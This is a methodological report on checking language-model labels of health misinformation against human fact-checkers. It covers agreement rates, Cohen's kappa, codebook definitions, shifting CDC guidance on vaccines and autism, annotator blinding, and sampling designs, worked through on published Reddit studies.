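# Validating language-model labels of health misinformation against human fact-checkers with agreement rates and Cohen's kappa

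## What a validation study does, shown on one example

A validation study checks labels that a machine has produced. In research on health misinformation, a team collects thousands of social-media posts, has a language model label each one "health misinformation" or "not", and then asks people to label some of the same posts. Comparing the two sets of labels gives an estimate of how often the model is right and which mistakes it makes. An LLM classifier is a language model used to label posts in this way, whether researchers prompt it with instructions or fine-tune it on examples. An annotator is a person who labels posts by a written rule, and is called a fact-checker when the rule requires looking up claims in sources. The codebook is the written rule together with its examples.

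### Why machines label and people check

Researchers use language models because there are often too many posts to label by hand. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, 2026) examines cancer misinformation in 134,213 posts from Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion forums. Two experts in cancer care labelled 400 of those posts, and language models handled the other 133,813. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes large-scale hand labelling as costly, slow and often inconsistent between annotators, but adds that it can still be cheaper for a small project.

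Labelling errors carry over into whatever the researchers do next. Suppose a model tends to miss misinformation that takes the form of a joke, and people joke more in one forum than in another. A comparison of the two forums will then be wrong even if the model labels most posts correctly. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 language models, then used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right on economics than another's. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models they tested, and for half with small models. The risk fell as models improved, so it is probably lower for the models of late 2026, but even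 highly accurate models produced some false conclusions.

Baumann and colleagues also reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 disregarded validation.

### Two kinds of agreement

A validation study usually reports two kinds of agreement, which are easy to confuse because they use the same units. The first is agreement among the annotators. If careful annotators use the same codebook and still keep labeling the same posts differently, the codebook is vague or the posts are hard, and there is no firm standard for judging a model. The second is agreement between the model and the final labels. A post's final label is the single label it has after the annotators resolve any disagreement, either by discussing it or by asking another person to decide.

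Pessianzadeh and colleagues measured their experts' agreement separately from the models' performance. Two experts labelled the 400 posts independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 on whether a post contained misinformation. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.) A third expert, an experienced oncologist, then settled the disputed posts, and the team left the oncologist's labels out of the kappa. They then scored 21 language models against the final labels, and the models they selected caught 98% of the misinformation posts. The kappa of 0.85 describes how well the experts agreed when using their codebook and doesn't depend on the models' results.

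Annotator agreement is still some guide to how a model will do, because models tend to match people less on tasks where people agree less with one another. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave three doctoral students and 13 language models the same codebooks for 14 political science tasks. They measured agreement on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, they averaged 0.61 with one another, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28, and those same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

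Baumann and colleagues, on the other hand, found no correlation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often the model's labels led to a wrong conclusion. The two results are compatible because the earlier one concerns whether labels match post by post, while this one concerns the statistics that researchers later build on those labels. Given both results, a team cannot report that its annotators agreed well and leave the reader to assume that the model did too.

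### The running example

Anik, Song and colleagues (2025) published a small validation of this kind in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation*. The paper is mainly about a system that writes polite, sourced replies to misinformation. They needed misinformation posts to build and test the system, and they describe in an appendix how they checked those posts.

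The researchers collected 4,968 posts and 17,223 comments about COVID-19, influenza and HIV from Reddit forums ranging from r/science to r/conspiracy. To keep costs down, they set aside about a thousand items for people to label, and recruited five annotators with backgrounds in information science. Three of them labelled 480 posts, and another set of three labelled 499 more, so at least one person must have worked in both rounds. The codebook defined misinformation as any "false, misleading, or unverified claim" about health, and referred annotators to bodies such as the World Health Organization. Each annotator fact-checked every post alone before choosing a label.

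Agreement between pairs of annotators was middling, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.67 in the first round and from 0.48 to 0.69 in the second. Satire, ambiguous claims and half-true posts caused much of the difficulty. The annotators discussed the posts they disagreed on and, if they were still unsure, consulted fact-checking sites such as Snopes. In the end, they labelled 330 posts as misinformation and 648 as not.

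Anik and colleagues then used these labels to fine-tune a classifier. They continued training an existing language model, RoBERTa-large, on labelled posts until it could assign the labels itself, and held back 20% of the data for testing. The classifier identified 68% of the misinformation in the test posts, and 82% of the posts it flagged were misinformation. It then found 831 more misinformation posts in the rest of the collection, bringing the dataset to 1,161. The final check mattered because more than 70% of the dataset came from the classifier.

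For this check, three annotators independently fact-checked a random sample of posts that the model had labelled. They discussed the posts they disagreed on, did more fact-checking, and settled on final labels. Anik and colleagues then compared the model's labels with these final labels. They give the sample size as 100, but 88.1% of 100 is not a whole number of posts. All the published percentages fit a sample of 101, so this report uses 101 from here on.

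| Comparison | Posts with matching labels, of 101 | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of annotators | 89 | 88.1% | 0.73 |
| Another pair | 90 | 89.1% | 0.75 |
| The remaining pair | 86 | 85.1% | 0.67 |
| Model and final labels | 89 | 88.1% | 0.73 |

The top and bottom rows have the same numbers by coincidence. In the top row, the two annotators gave the same label to 89 posts. In the bottom row, the model gave 89 posts the label the annotators eventually agreed on. The 12 mismatched posts in one row may not be the same as the 12 in the other.

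*Speaking at the Right Level* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, reports the same three annotator agreement rates, three kappas and two figures for the model. It describes them as a check on "automatically labeled posts" but does not name the model that labelled them. Elsewhere, it states that human annotators identified the misinformation, 440 posts out of 3,872. The two papers should be counted as one validation of the RoBERTa-large classifier, not as a validation and a replication.

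RoBERTa-large is old and small by current standards. Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook AI introduced it in *RoBERTa* (2019) as an improved way of training an earlier model, BERT. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 instead give a generative model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the codebook and a post and prompt it for a label. Pessianzadeh and colleagues did this with all 21 of their models. In a test on Portuguese WhatsApp messages in *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, prompted without fine-tuning, did as well as the best of the older, trained classifiers.

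The check is the same for both sorts of model, because it needs only a list of posts, the model's labels and the final labels. The main precaution is also the same. Fang and colleagues insist that the posts used for scoring stay out of both the training data and the prompt, since a model that has already been given the answers will look better than it is. Pessianzadeh and colleagues, for instance, used ten labelled posts as examples in their prompts and scored their models on the remaining 390.

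### The two-by-two table

A classifier can flag a harmless post or miss a post that is misinformation. Percent agreement counts these two mistakes equally, although they have different consequences. To count them separately, researchers sort the posts into a two-by-two table, with the model's label on one side and the final label on the other.

Anik and colleagues did not publish their table, so the counts below are invented to fit their published figures of 101 posts, 89 matches and a kappa of 0.73. The sample must have included posts the model did not flag, because kappa would have been zero if the model had given every post the same label.

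| | Final label: misinformation | Final label: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: misinformation** | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| **Model: not** | 6 | 61 | 67 |
| **Total** | 34 | 67 | 101 |

The model and the fact-checkers agree on the 28 posts that both call misinformation and the 61 that neither does. The percent agreement is therefore 89 out of 101, or 88.1%.

Prevalence is the share of posts that are misinformation. Here it is 34 of 101, or 34%, about the same as in the posts the annotators had labelled by hand earlier (330 of 978). Prevalence in a sample can differ greatly from prevalence in the whole collection. In the cancer study, 40% of the 400 expert-labelled posts were misinformation, because the team had picked posts that models had flagged. In the full collection, their chosen models jointly flagged only 1.29% of posts.

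Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of misinformation posts that the model flags. The fact-checkers labeled 34 posts as misinformation and the model flagged 28 of them, so sensitivity is 82%. Specificity is the share of posts without misinformation that the model does not flag. There were 67 of these posts and the model did not flag 61, so specificity is 91%.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are misinformation. In the top row of the table, the model flagged 34 posts and was right about 28, so precision is also 82%. Sensitivity and precision are equal here only because the made-up counts include six missed posts and six false alarms. Which measure matters more depends on how the labels will be used. Someone estimating how much misinformation circulates in a forum will worry about the posts the model missed. Anik and colleagues wanted misinformation posts to write replies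 to, so false alarms were the bigger problem for them, since each one would put a harmless post into the dataset.

Other tables fit the published figures just as well. For example, the model and the people could both have flagged 27 posts as misinformation, with 9 flagged only by the model, 3 only by the people, and 62 by neither. The model still matches the final labels on 89 posts and kappa still rounds to 0.73, but sensitivity rises to 90% and precision drops to 75%. If the sample was typical, a precision of 82% would mean that around 147 of the 831 added posts were not misinformation, while 75% would mean about 208. Readers can't tell from the agreement rate and kappa which estimate is closer to the truth, but they could if the paper had printed the four counts.

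The 88.1% agreement that Anik and colleagues report is also higher than the classifier's earlier test results would predict. On the held-back test posts, which contained the two labels in roughly equal numbers, the classifier had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 84%, so it was right about 76% of the time. The validation sample probably held more posts that were not misinformation, which the classifier labels more accurately. But even with misinformation making up only a third of the sample, those rates would give agreement of about 79%. Luck could account for part of the difference in a sample this small. The annotators may also have been able to see the model's label while they worked, which might have drawn their judgments towards it. Anik and colleagues do not mention whether they hid the label.

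## Writing the labelling rule and choosing the annotators

Before anyone labels a post, the research team has to define health misinformation in the codebook. There is no standard definition. A Pulitzer Center article cites a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts, who often disagreed about which kinds of content count. In the same article, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan objects to calling a Chicago Tribune story misinformation. The story correctly reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, but its headline left readers to suspect the vaccine.

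The definition can change a study's main result. One 2020 paper counted only fabricated news and estimated that it made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. Including stories like the Tribune's would have raised that share.

### Deciding what counts

The codebook must state whether annotators label a whole post or a single claim within it. In *Using Machine Learning–Based Approaches for the Detection and Classification of Human Papillomavirus*, Du, Preston and colleagues (2021) counted a Reddit post about the HPV vaccine as misinformation if it contained at least one type of vaccine misinformation. Anik and colleagues also labelled whole posts. Labelling whole posts suits a classifier that gives each post one label, but it makes long posts more likely to count as misinformation. If one claim in ten is false and the false claims fall at random, a post with one claim has a 10% chance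 of containing misinformation and a post with five claims has a 41% chance.

Two annotators can also give a long post the same label for different reasons. Pessianzadeh and colleagues recorded the passage that supported each misinformation label, so readers can see whether the annotators objected to the same passage.

The rule also has to specify whether misinformation includes claims that haven't been shown to be false. Anik and colleagues included unverified claims. Vraga and Bode (2020), in *Defining Misinformation and Understanding its Bounded Nature*, use a narrower definition, which counts information as misinformation if it is "incorrect based on the best available evidence from relevant experts at the time". An untested claim is therefore misinformation under the first definition until someone confirms it, but under Vraga and Bode's only once experts have evidence against it.

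One post from the cancer study could receive different labels under the two definitions. Its author describes an experiment in which a seed extract inactivated breast cancer cells, and reports that the researchers found this promising for prevention and treatment. An annotator using Anik and colleagues' definition could fairly call the post misinformation, because a result in a laboratory dish does not verify that the extract works in people. An annotator using Vraga and Bode's definition would have to ask whether experts consider the claim incorrect, and they probably don't if the post describes the experiment accurately.

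If the definition includes unverified claims, careless checking raises the count of misinformation, because an annotator who searches badly and finds nothing will tend to apply that label. Vraga and Bode's test avoids this, but it gives annotators little help early in an epidemic, when experts may not yet have examined a claim. It also leaves some doubt about how to label posts that are accurate but misleading. The definition in the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) addresses those posts directly by including claims that a text "asserts or implies".

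Some teams include harm in their definition of misinformation. Pessianzadeh and colleagues defined cancer misinformation as false, misleading or scientifically unsupported claims that may lead to harmful consequences. Their two experts agreed poorly on how risky a post was, with a kappa of 0.30. Of the 161 posts with a final label of misinformation, 93 were also labelled "low risk", meaning they were likely to have little or no effect on health behaviour, so the experts seem to have judged mainly whether the claims were accurate. Asking about harm as a separate question keeps that difficult judgment out of the main label.

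### Questions, stories, jokes and rebuttals

Pessianzadeh and colleagues also reviewed the posts that their experts had labelled differently and found three main patterns. One was that questions were hard to tell from assertions. For example, someone suggested an Epsom salt soak for an inflamed prostate and asked whether anybody had tried it. This person passed the idea on without claiming that it works. A codebook can handle such posts by counting a question as misinformation only when it presupposes a false claim. Under this rule, "Why do vaccines make cancer come back?" would count, but "Can vaccines make cancer come back?" would not.

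Personal stories also caused disagreement. One author wrote that a holistic doctor had prescribed ivermectin, a drug against parasites, and that it had shrunk the author's enlarged prostate. Fact-checkers can't find out what happened to this person's prostate, but they can look up whether ivermectin shrinks prostates in general. Another author had stopped all regular medication except the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, and was relying on acupuncture, homeopathy and movement. That may be dangerous, but the post only describes what the author is doing, and it's hard to find a factual claim in it to check. A team could tell annotators to count a story only if the author draws a general conclusion from it or recommends the treatment to others.

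The remaining pattern involved posts that rested on preliminary evidence, as with the seed extract, or had only a loose connection to cancer. In one of the loosely connected posts, the author told a story about astronauts drinking iodine and asked about kelp, saw palmetto and other supplements for prostate problems. The experts had to decide whether this post was about cancer. The codebook needs to define which posts count as being about cancer and set a minimum standard of evidence, such as a rule that experiments on cells cannot support a claim about patients.

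The labelling rule needs an instruction for satire. Anik and colleagues collected posts from forums such as r/CoronavirusCirclejerk and r/ChurchofCOVID, whose names suggest mockery, but their published definition does not cover jokes. Pessianzadeh and colleagues treated satire as a possible type of misinformation because readers may mistake a joke for fact. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) gave satire a separate label in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, their study of posts about the 2024 US election. The models in that study did worst on satire, identifying 68% of the posts that people had labelled as satire, compared with 90% for speculation.

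People often repeat a falsehood to rebut it, and a rule based only on whether a post "contains" misinformation can include those posts. In the cancer study, 12 of the 161 misinformation posts had a further label showing that the author rejected the false claim. Whether to count such posts depends on the study's purpose. A researcher measuring how often people come across a false claim might want them. Anik and colleagues were looking for posts to correct, so they did not need posts whose authors had already corrected the claim.

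The last choice is whether to allow "unclear" as an answer. If it isn't allowed, annotators have to guess on posts they cannot settle, and their guesses will often differ. But annotators can also use "unclear" to avoid difficult posts, and if the team then drops those posts, both the annotators and the model will look better. The codebook should therefore require a reason for each "unclear", and the team should decide before labelling begins how to handle those posts. Pessianzadeh and colleagues had only four "unclear" posts among 400.

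### Naming the authorities and a date

Fact-checkers need to know which sources settle a claim. Anik and colleagues named the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US National Institutes of Health, but gave no date or order of priority. Four months after they published their paper in July 2025, the CDC reversed its public position on one of the best-known false claims about vaccines.

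The CDC's page on autism and vaccines used to state that studies show no link between the two, as a saved copy confirms. The agency rewrote the page on 19 November 2025, and Kekatos (2025) reported the change for ABC News the next day in *CDC webpage says link between autism and vaccines has been ignored*. The new version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* described "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a footnote explaining that the heading remained under an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee.

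In July 2026 the CDC replaced that footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. The CDC did not change the main claim, which still appeared in a copy of the page from September 2026. According to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*, the July revision also kept a reference to a recently retracted 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine.

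The CDC had no new study showing that vaccines cause autism. Instead, it changed the standard of proof to ruling out every possible effect, which no amount of research can do. In Pharmacy Times' *CDC’s Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics called the CDC's new statement false. She pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people, that found no link.

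For a codebook that names the CDC as an authority, the rewrite can reverse a label. The three posts below are invented.

| Post | Judged by the CDC page before 19 November 2025 | Judged by the CDC page afterwards | Judged by the weight of scientific evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines cause autism." | Misinformation | Unsettled, because the page treats it as possible | Misinformation |
| "Vaccines do not cause autism." | Not misinformation | Misinformation, if the annotator reads the page literally | Not misinformation |
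| "Nobody has ruled out that baby vaccines cause autism." | Misinformation | Not misinformation | Misinformation, if the rule covers what a post implies |

Anik and colleagues probably collected posts like these, because their search terms included "vaccine" and "autism" and one of their forums was r/vaccineautismevidence. A team that reused their codebook today and sent annotators to the live CDC page could get different labels for the same posts.

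Adding more agencies to the list would not solve the problem, because they may contradict one another. Even "the CDC" can be ambiguous. *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (HealthDay, 2025) noted that other CDC pages still said there was no link between vaccines and autism. A codebook that relies on the agency would also not match what many doctors now do. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) found that many pediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for trustworthy information. Naming particular documents, such as systematic reviews and guidelines from medical societies, is safer, provided the codebook's authors save a copy of each and state which one prevails in a conflict. A rule based on the weight of evidence depends less on any single agency but requires annotators who can weigh evidence.

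The codebook should say whether annotators judge a post by the evidence available when its author wrote it or by the evidence available now, because official guidance changes even when agencies behave normally. In March 2020 the CDC did not advise healthy people to wear masks in public, and in early April it began to. Someone who repeated the March advice at the time was passing on official guidance. A team needs to use the evidence from the time of the post if it is studying whether people spread claims already known to be false, and current evidence if it is deciding which old posts could mislead a reader today.

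Put together, these choices make a rule of about a hundred words. A team might write:

> Label a post "misinformation" if it asserts or clearly implies a health claim that contradicts the documents in the attached list, as they stood on 1 March 2026. If the documents conflict, follow the one higher on the list. Do not count a claim merely because you found no evidence for it. Count a question only if it takes a false claim for granted. Count a personal story only if the author draws a general conclusion from it. Do not count obvious satire, or posts that quote a false claim to reject it. If you cannot decide after ten minutes, choose "unclear" and write down why.

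Another team could reasonably write almost every line of the rule differently, as long as two annotators who read it would handle the same difficult post the same way.

### Giving the model the same rule

When a model and the annotators disagree, the model may have made a mistake, or it may have used a different rule or had less information. Anik and colleagues' fact-checkers had a written definition, examples, and access to outside sources. The RoBERTa-large classifier had none of these and learned only from the labels people had given other posts. It also processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each post, or roughly 100 words, so the annotators could find a false claim near the end of a long post that was missing from the model's input.

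Researchers who prompt a generative model can put the annotators' rule in the prompt, but small differences between the two tasks often remain. Pessianzadeh and colleagues gave their models a definition of misinformation but let them answer only "yes" or "no", with "no" for posts that had too little information. The experts could also choose "unclear". Only four posts were unclear, so this hardly affected the scores, but it could matter in a collection with more borderline cases. Wang and colleagues gave people and models identical instructions and definitions, but the labelling website could not display emojis, so the people saw the posts without them. Fewer than 10% of the posts had any, but an emoji is sometimes the only sign that an author is joking.

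The fact-checkers and the model should follow the same labelling rule, but they need not have the same evidence. A final label should be correct, so fact-checkers should look up whatever they need, even if the model cannot search. If the model then misses a false claim because it could not look it up, that is still a real error, and it will affect anyone who uses the model's labels. To test whether better evidence would help, the team can run the model again with the relevant documents in the prompt.

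The list of authorities belongs in the prompt too, because their guidance can change, as the CDC's did in November 2025. A model without web access may rely on what the agency published before then, while an annotator opens the current page. A model that can search might find either version. Specifying a saved document and a date prevents this kind of disagreement, which would otherwise look like an error by the model.

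### How often careful people disagree

Annotators often disagree about health posts even with a codebook. In Anik and colleagues' first labelling rounds, the kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. In 2021, Du and colleagues found slightly lower agreement on HPV vaccine posts. Their three annotators, who worked in biomedical informatics and public health, trained on 100 posts. They labelled the posts separately, then discussed them all and settled remaining disputes by majority vote. They then divided most of the posts among themselves, so a typical post had only one person's label. To measure agreement, all three independently labelled another 200 posts, and the kappas were 0.47, 0.52 and 0.56.

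Part of the difficulty may have come from the codebook. Du and colleagues counted "civil liberties and ideologies" as a type of misinformation, and this category included objections to vaccination on religious, moral or legal grounds. A parent who writes that the state has no right to require a vaccine is expressing an opinion, which a fact-checker cannot show to be false. The study's classifiers are now out of date, but a team using the newest model would face the same problem if it used the same category.

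The experts in the cancer study did much better, with a kappa of 0.85. They knew the subject, dealt with one group of diseases, and had easier posts, because the researchers had chosen ones on which several language models already agreed. We can't tell how much each of these helped. When the same experts judged an author's stance towards the misinformation, their kappa fell to 0.49. A team labelling randomly chosen posts on many health topics should expect agreement closer to Anik and colleagues' figures than to 0.85.

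A pilot round helps find weaknesses in the rule before the main labelling begins. The annotators label perhaps 50 or 100 posts separately, compare their answers, and rewrite the parts of the codebook that caused disagreements. Those posts should stay out of the validation sample because the annotators have already discussed the answers.

### Choosing the people

Researchers usually choose students and research assistants as annotators because they are available and have time to learn the codebook. Annotators with a background in information science, like those in Anik and colleagues' study, can check a common claim about vaccines if the codebook gives them good sources. They are more likely to struggle with a post about the dose of a cancer drug, because they may not recognise that a plausible sentence is wrong.

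Clinicians can recognise health misinformation, but their time is expensive and they don't always agree with one another. In *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge the severity of outbreaks of conjunctivitis, an eye infection, from social-media posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while their agreement with the language model was 0.69. A short post may not contain enough information to judge severity, even for someone with medical training. The study was not about misinformation, but clinicians face the same limit when a post is too vague to check.

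Professional fact-checkers are used to tracing claims to their sources, but the evidence on how well they agree is mixed. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared ratings of politicians' statements by PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both organisations had checked only about one statement in ten, and their kappa on those statements was 0.52. They agreed well on outright falsehoods but less well on partly true statements. *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found closer agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes. Among the 749 claims both had checked, only one pair of verdicts conflicted after the researchers adjusted for minor differences in ratings.

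Differences in how the teams treated partial truths explain at least some of the gap. If one organisation rates a claim "false" and another rates it "mostly false", a strict comparison counts a disagreement and a lenient one does not. A codebook with only two labels removes many of these distinctions, but annotators then have to give each half-true post one label or the other. Professional fact-checkers also tend to choose claims they can settle, whereas annotators in a validation study have to label everything in the sample, including vague posts that a fact-checking organisation would skip.

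Crowds of paid online workers can come close to professionals when researchers combine enough of their answers. In *Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers research 207 news articles and 1,128 Americans rate the same articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group matched the professionals' average about as closely as the professionals matched one another. This result applies to averages, and one crowd worker is no substitute for one fact-checker. The study also used news articles, which tend to be better written and easier to understand than Reddit comments.

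Wang and colleagues had 34 crowd workers label 1,000 election posts, with three workers per post, and found that the workers' political views influenced their labels. Vaccination has also become a political subject in the United States, so a panel that leans one way could shift the labels on vaccine posts. The workers in that study were experienced, had high approval ratings, and earned the equivalent of $15 an hour. Even on the best sets of labels, their agreement averaged 0.62 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, while the best combination of models averaged 0.70. The models were more consistent with one another, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate, since models can share the same mistake.

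For most health studies, trained annotators with good sources and a clinician to consult are a reasonable compromise. For a specialised subject, at least two of the annotators should know it well. The published paper should give the annotators' qualifications, their training and the time they had for each post, because readers need these details to interpret the agreement rate.

### Keeping the labels independent

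Two annotators work independently if neither knows the other's answer before giving their own. If one can see that a colleague has already labelled a post misinformation, it is easier to agree, and their kappa will partly reflect a reluctance to disagree. Discussion is useful afterwards, when the annotators settle their final labels, but the team has to save the original answers first and calculate agreement from those.

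Blinding means hiding both the model's label and the other annotators' labels, so each annotator should see only the post and any context the codebook allows. If the spreadsheet lists all the flagged posts first, or the file name contains the word "positive", annotators will soon work out what the model decided. Shuffling the posts and removing every field the model produced takes a few minutes. Annotators also shouldn't know what share of the sample the model flagged, since they may try to match it.

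Anik and colleagues write that their annotators fact-checked model-labelled posts, "assessing their accuracy". This could mean that the annotators labelled the posts from scratch, or that they saw each label and judged whether it was right. Agreement was 88.1%, compared with the roughly 79% expected from the classifier's test results. If annotators saw the labels and accepted a little over 40% of those they would otherwise have disagreed with, that alone would explain the gap. There is no evidence that this happened, but only a description of the blinding could rule it out.

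Experiments show that the risk is real. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five crowd workers tagged each of 200 quotes using a codebook. A control group saw only the text. Three other groups also saw tags suggested by a language model, either GPT-4 or Llama. The tags were labelled "suggested tags" for one group and "suggested tags from AI" for another, and for the third a coloured highlight drew attention to the suggestion.

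Workers who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall mix of tags. They didn't work faster, but they felt more confident. The models scored higher when the researchers judged them against these assisted tags. The same thing would happen in a validation study without blinding, where the annotators would move towards the model's labels and the team would report that the model agrees with people. The tagging task was subjective, and many quotes had several defensible answers. A fact-checker who finds a source that plainly contradicts the model may resist its suggestion more easily, but ambiguous posts matter most for agreement.

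Some teams deliberately show annotators the model's label, because correcting labels seems quicker than starting from nothing. This may be acceptable for cleaning up a dataset, but it is a poor way to measure the model, because the annotators' errors will no longer be independent of the model's errors.

Annotators can also consult a language model before choosing a label. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The study involved only 44 workers, and they had more reason to use a model than annotators do, because writing a summary takes longer than choosing a label. But chatbots are far more common now, and an annotator needs only seconds to paste in a post and ask whether it is true.

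If annotators ask a chatbot for verdicts, the study compares one model with another while reporting a comparison with people. Two annotators who consult the same chatbot will also agree more often, which raises kappa and hides the problem. Even annotators who avoid chatbots may see an AI-written answer above the results when they search for a claim. The codebook should therefore tell annotators not to ask a chatbot for a verdict and to open the listed documents directly. It should also ask them to save a link and the relevant passage for each decision. These records don't prove that annotators worked alone, but the team can inspect them when two annotators disagree.

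## Choosing which posts to check, and how many

A random sample was adequate for Anik and colleagues because misinformation probably made up about a third of it. In the cancer collection, models flagged only two or three posts in a hundred, so a random sample of 100 might contain two examples of misinformation, or none. A team that needs more examples has to pick posts in some other way, and how it picks them determines which of the model's error rates the sample can measure.

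To compare the options, suppose a collection has 10,000 posts, of which 200 (2%) are misinformation. The model flags 160 of those 200, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also flags 196 of the 9,800 other posts, so its specificity is 98%. Of the 356 posts it flags, 45% are misinformation. The team knows none of these rates in advance and can afford to have 400 posts fact-checked.

### Four ways to draw the sample

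In a simple random sample, every post has the same chance of selection. The sample resembles the collection, so the team can estimate prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and precision directly from the two-by-two table. But if 2% of posts are misinformation, a sample of 400 would include only about 8 of them, and could by chance include only 3. Some teams check far fewer posts. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 50 labelling and measurement tasks from leading journals in *Validating LLMs in social science* and found a case where people had labelled 50 posts out of 68,000. At the same prevalence, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no misinformation.

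Random samples are most useful for measuring prevalence. For *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026), Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues had professional fact-checkers label 500 posts from each of six platforms in each of four European countries. Posts with more views were more likely to be selected, so the results describe what people saw rather than what they posted. A random sample represents only the collection it came from, and the researchers had gathered most of the posts by keyword search. They found that the choice of keywords could add more uncertainty than the sampling did.

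In a stratified sample, the team draws separately from the flagged and unflagged posts. It might check 200 of the 356 flagged posts and 200 of the 9,644 unflagged ones. Annotators would find about 90 misinformation posts in the flagged group and perhaps one in the other. To estimate totals for the whole collection, the team weights each checked post by the number of posts it represents, which is 1.78 for a flagged post and 48 for an unflagged one. The estimated totals are 160 misinformation posts caught and 48 missed, which gives a sensitivity of 77%, close to the true 80%.

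Without the weights, the model would seem to catch 90 of 91 misinformation posts, a sensitivity of 99%, and its specificity would be 64% instead of 98%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises in screening studies when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a standard correction, which uses the patients who had the definitive test to estimate how many of the others have the disease.

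*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that weighting works even with a poor classifier, which makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because a person labels every sampled post. However, each unflagged post carries a heavy weight, so a few missed posts can change the estimate a lot. If the annotators in the example found no missed posts, estimated sensitivity would be 100%, and if they found two it would be 62%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports the same problem in simulated medical data with few missed cases. In *Agile Modeling* (2023), an image classification project, the researchers decided against weights partly because their largest group would have needed an extremely large one.

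Using more groups helps if the model gives each post a score. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) divided paragraphs into ten groups by how likely a model thought each was to be about wages, and sampled 60 from each group. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical error in the sensitivity estimate was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", the team can run a second model and treat the posts on which the two disagree as a separate group. Missed misinformation is probably concentrated there, so those posts deserve extra checking.

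An enriched sample is any sample with a higher share of misinformation than the collection it came from. The stratified sample above is enriched too, but many studies report results from enriched samples without weighting them. Unweighted results can show whether annotators apply the codebook consistently and allow a rough comparison of models on the same posts, but they do not give a model's error rates in the collection. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports 92.4% agreement between a model and an annotator on 2,959 labels, and states that this figure describes a targeted sample, not the accuracy of the labels in general.

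*The As-If Machine* (2026) shows how much the choice of sample can affect kappa. The researchers had a model pick out survey comments showing that participants already knew an issue or had become surer of their views. It picked about 10% of comments. Two people then labelled 100 random comments and 100 others, including 55 chosen because an earlier prompt had flagged them. On all 200 comments, the model's kappas with the two people were 0.91 and 0.80. On the random 100, they were 0.71 and 0.66, while the two people's kappa with each other fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. The random 100 included only 9 to 13 positive comments, so chance may explain some of the model's drop. The researchers also warn that choosing posts by a model's label can inflate agreement with that model.

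Checking only flagged posts is the simplest design. It measures precision well, but it cannot measure sensitivity because nobody checks the posts the model didn't flag. It also makes kappa useless. Suppose annotators check 100 flagged posts and confirm 90. Percent agreement is 90%, the same as precision. Since the model gave every post the same label, chance agreement is also 90%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. Kappa would still be zero if they had confirmed 60 posts or 99. If they confirm all 100, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

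| Design | What it can estimate for the collection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Few misinformation posts if prevalence is low |
| Stratified by the model's label, weighted back | The same four measures | Sensitivity depends on a handful of missed posts |
| Enriched, not weighted | None of the four reliably | Rates reflect how the team chose the posts |
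| Flagged posts only | Precision | No sensitivity or specificity, and kappa is zero |

Checking only flagged posts would have suited Anik and colleagues quite well, since false alarms were their main concern and their random sample probably included only about 34 flagged posts.

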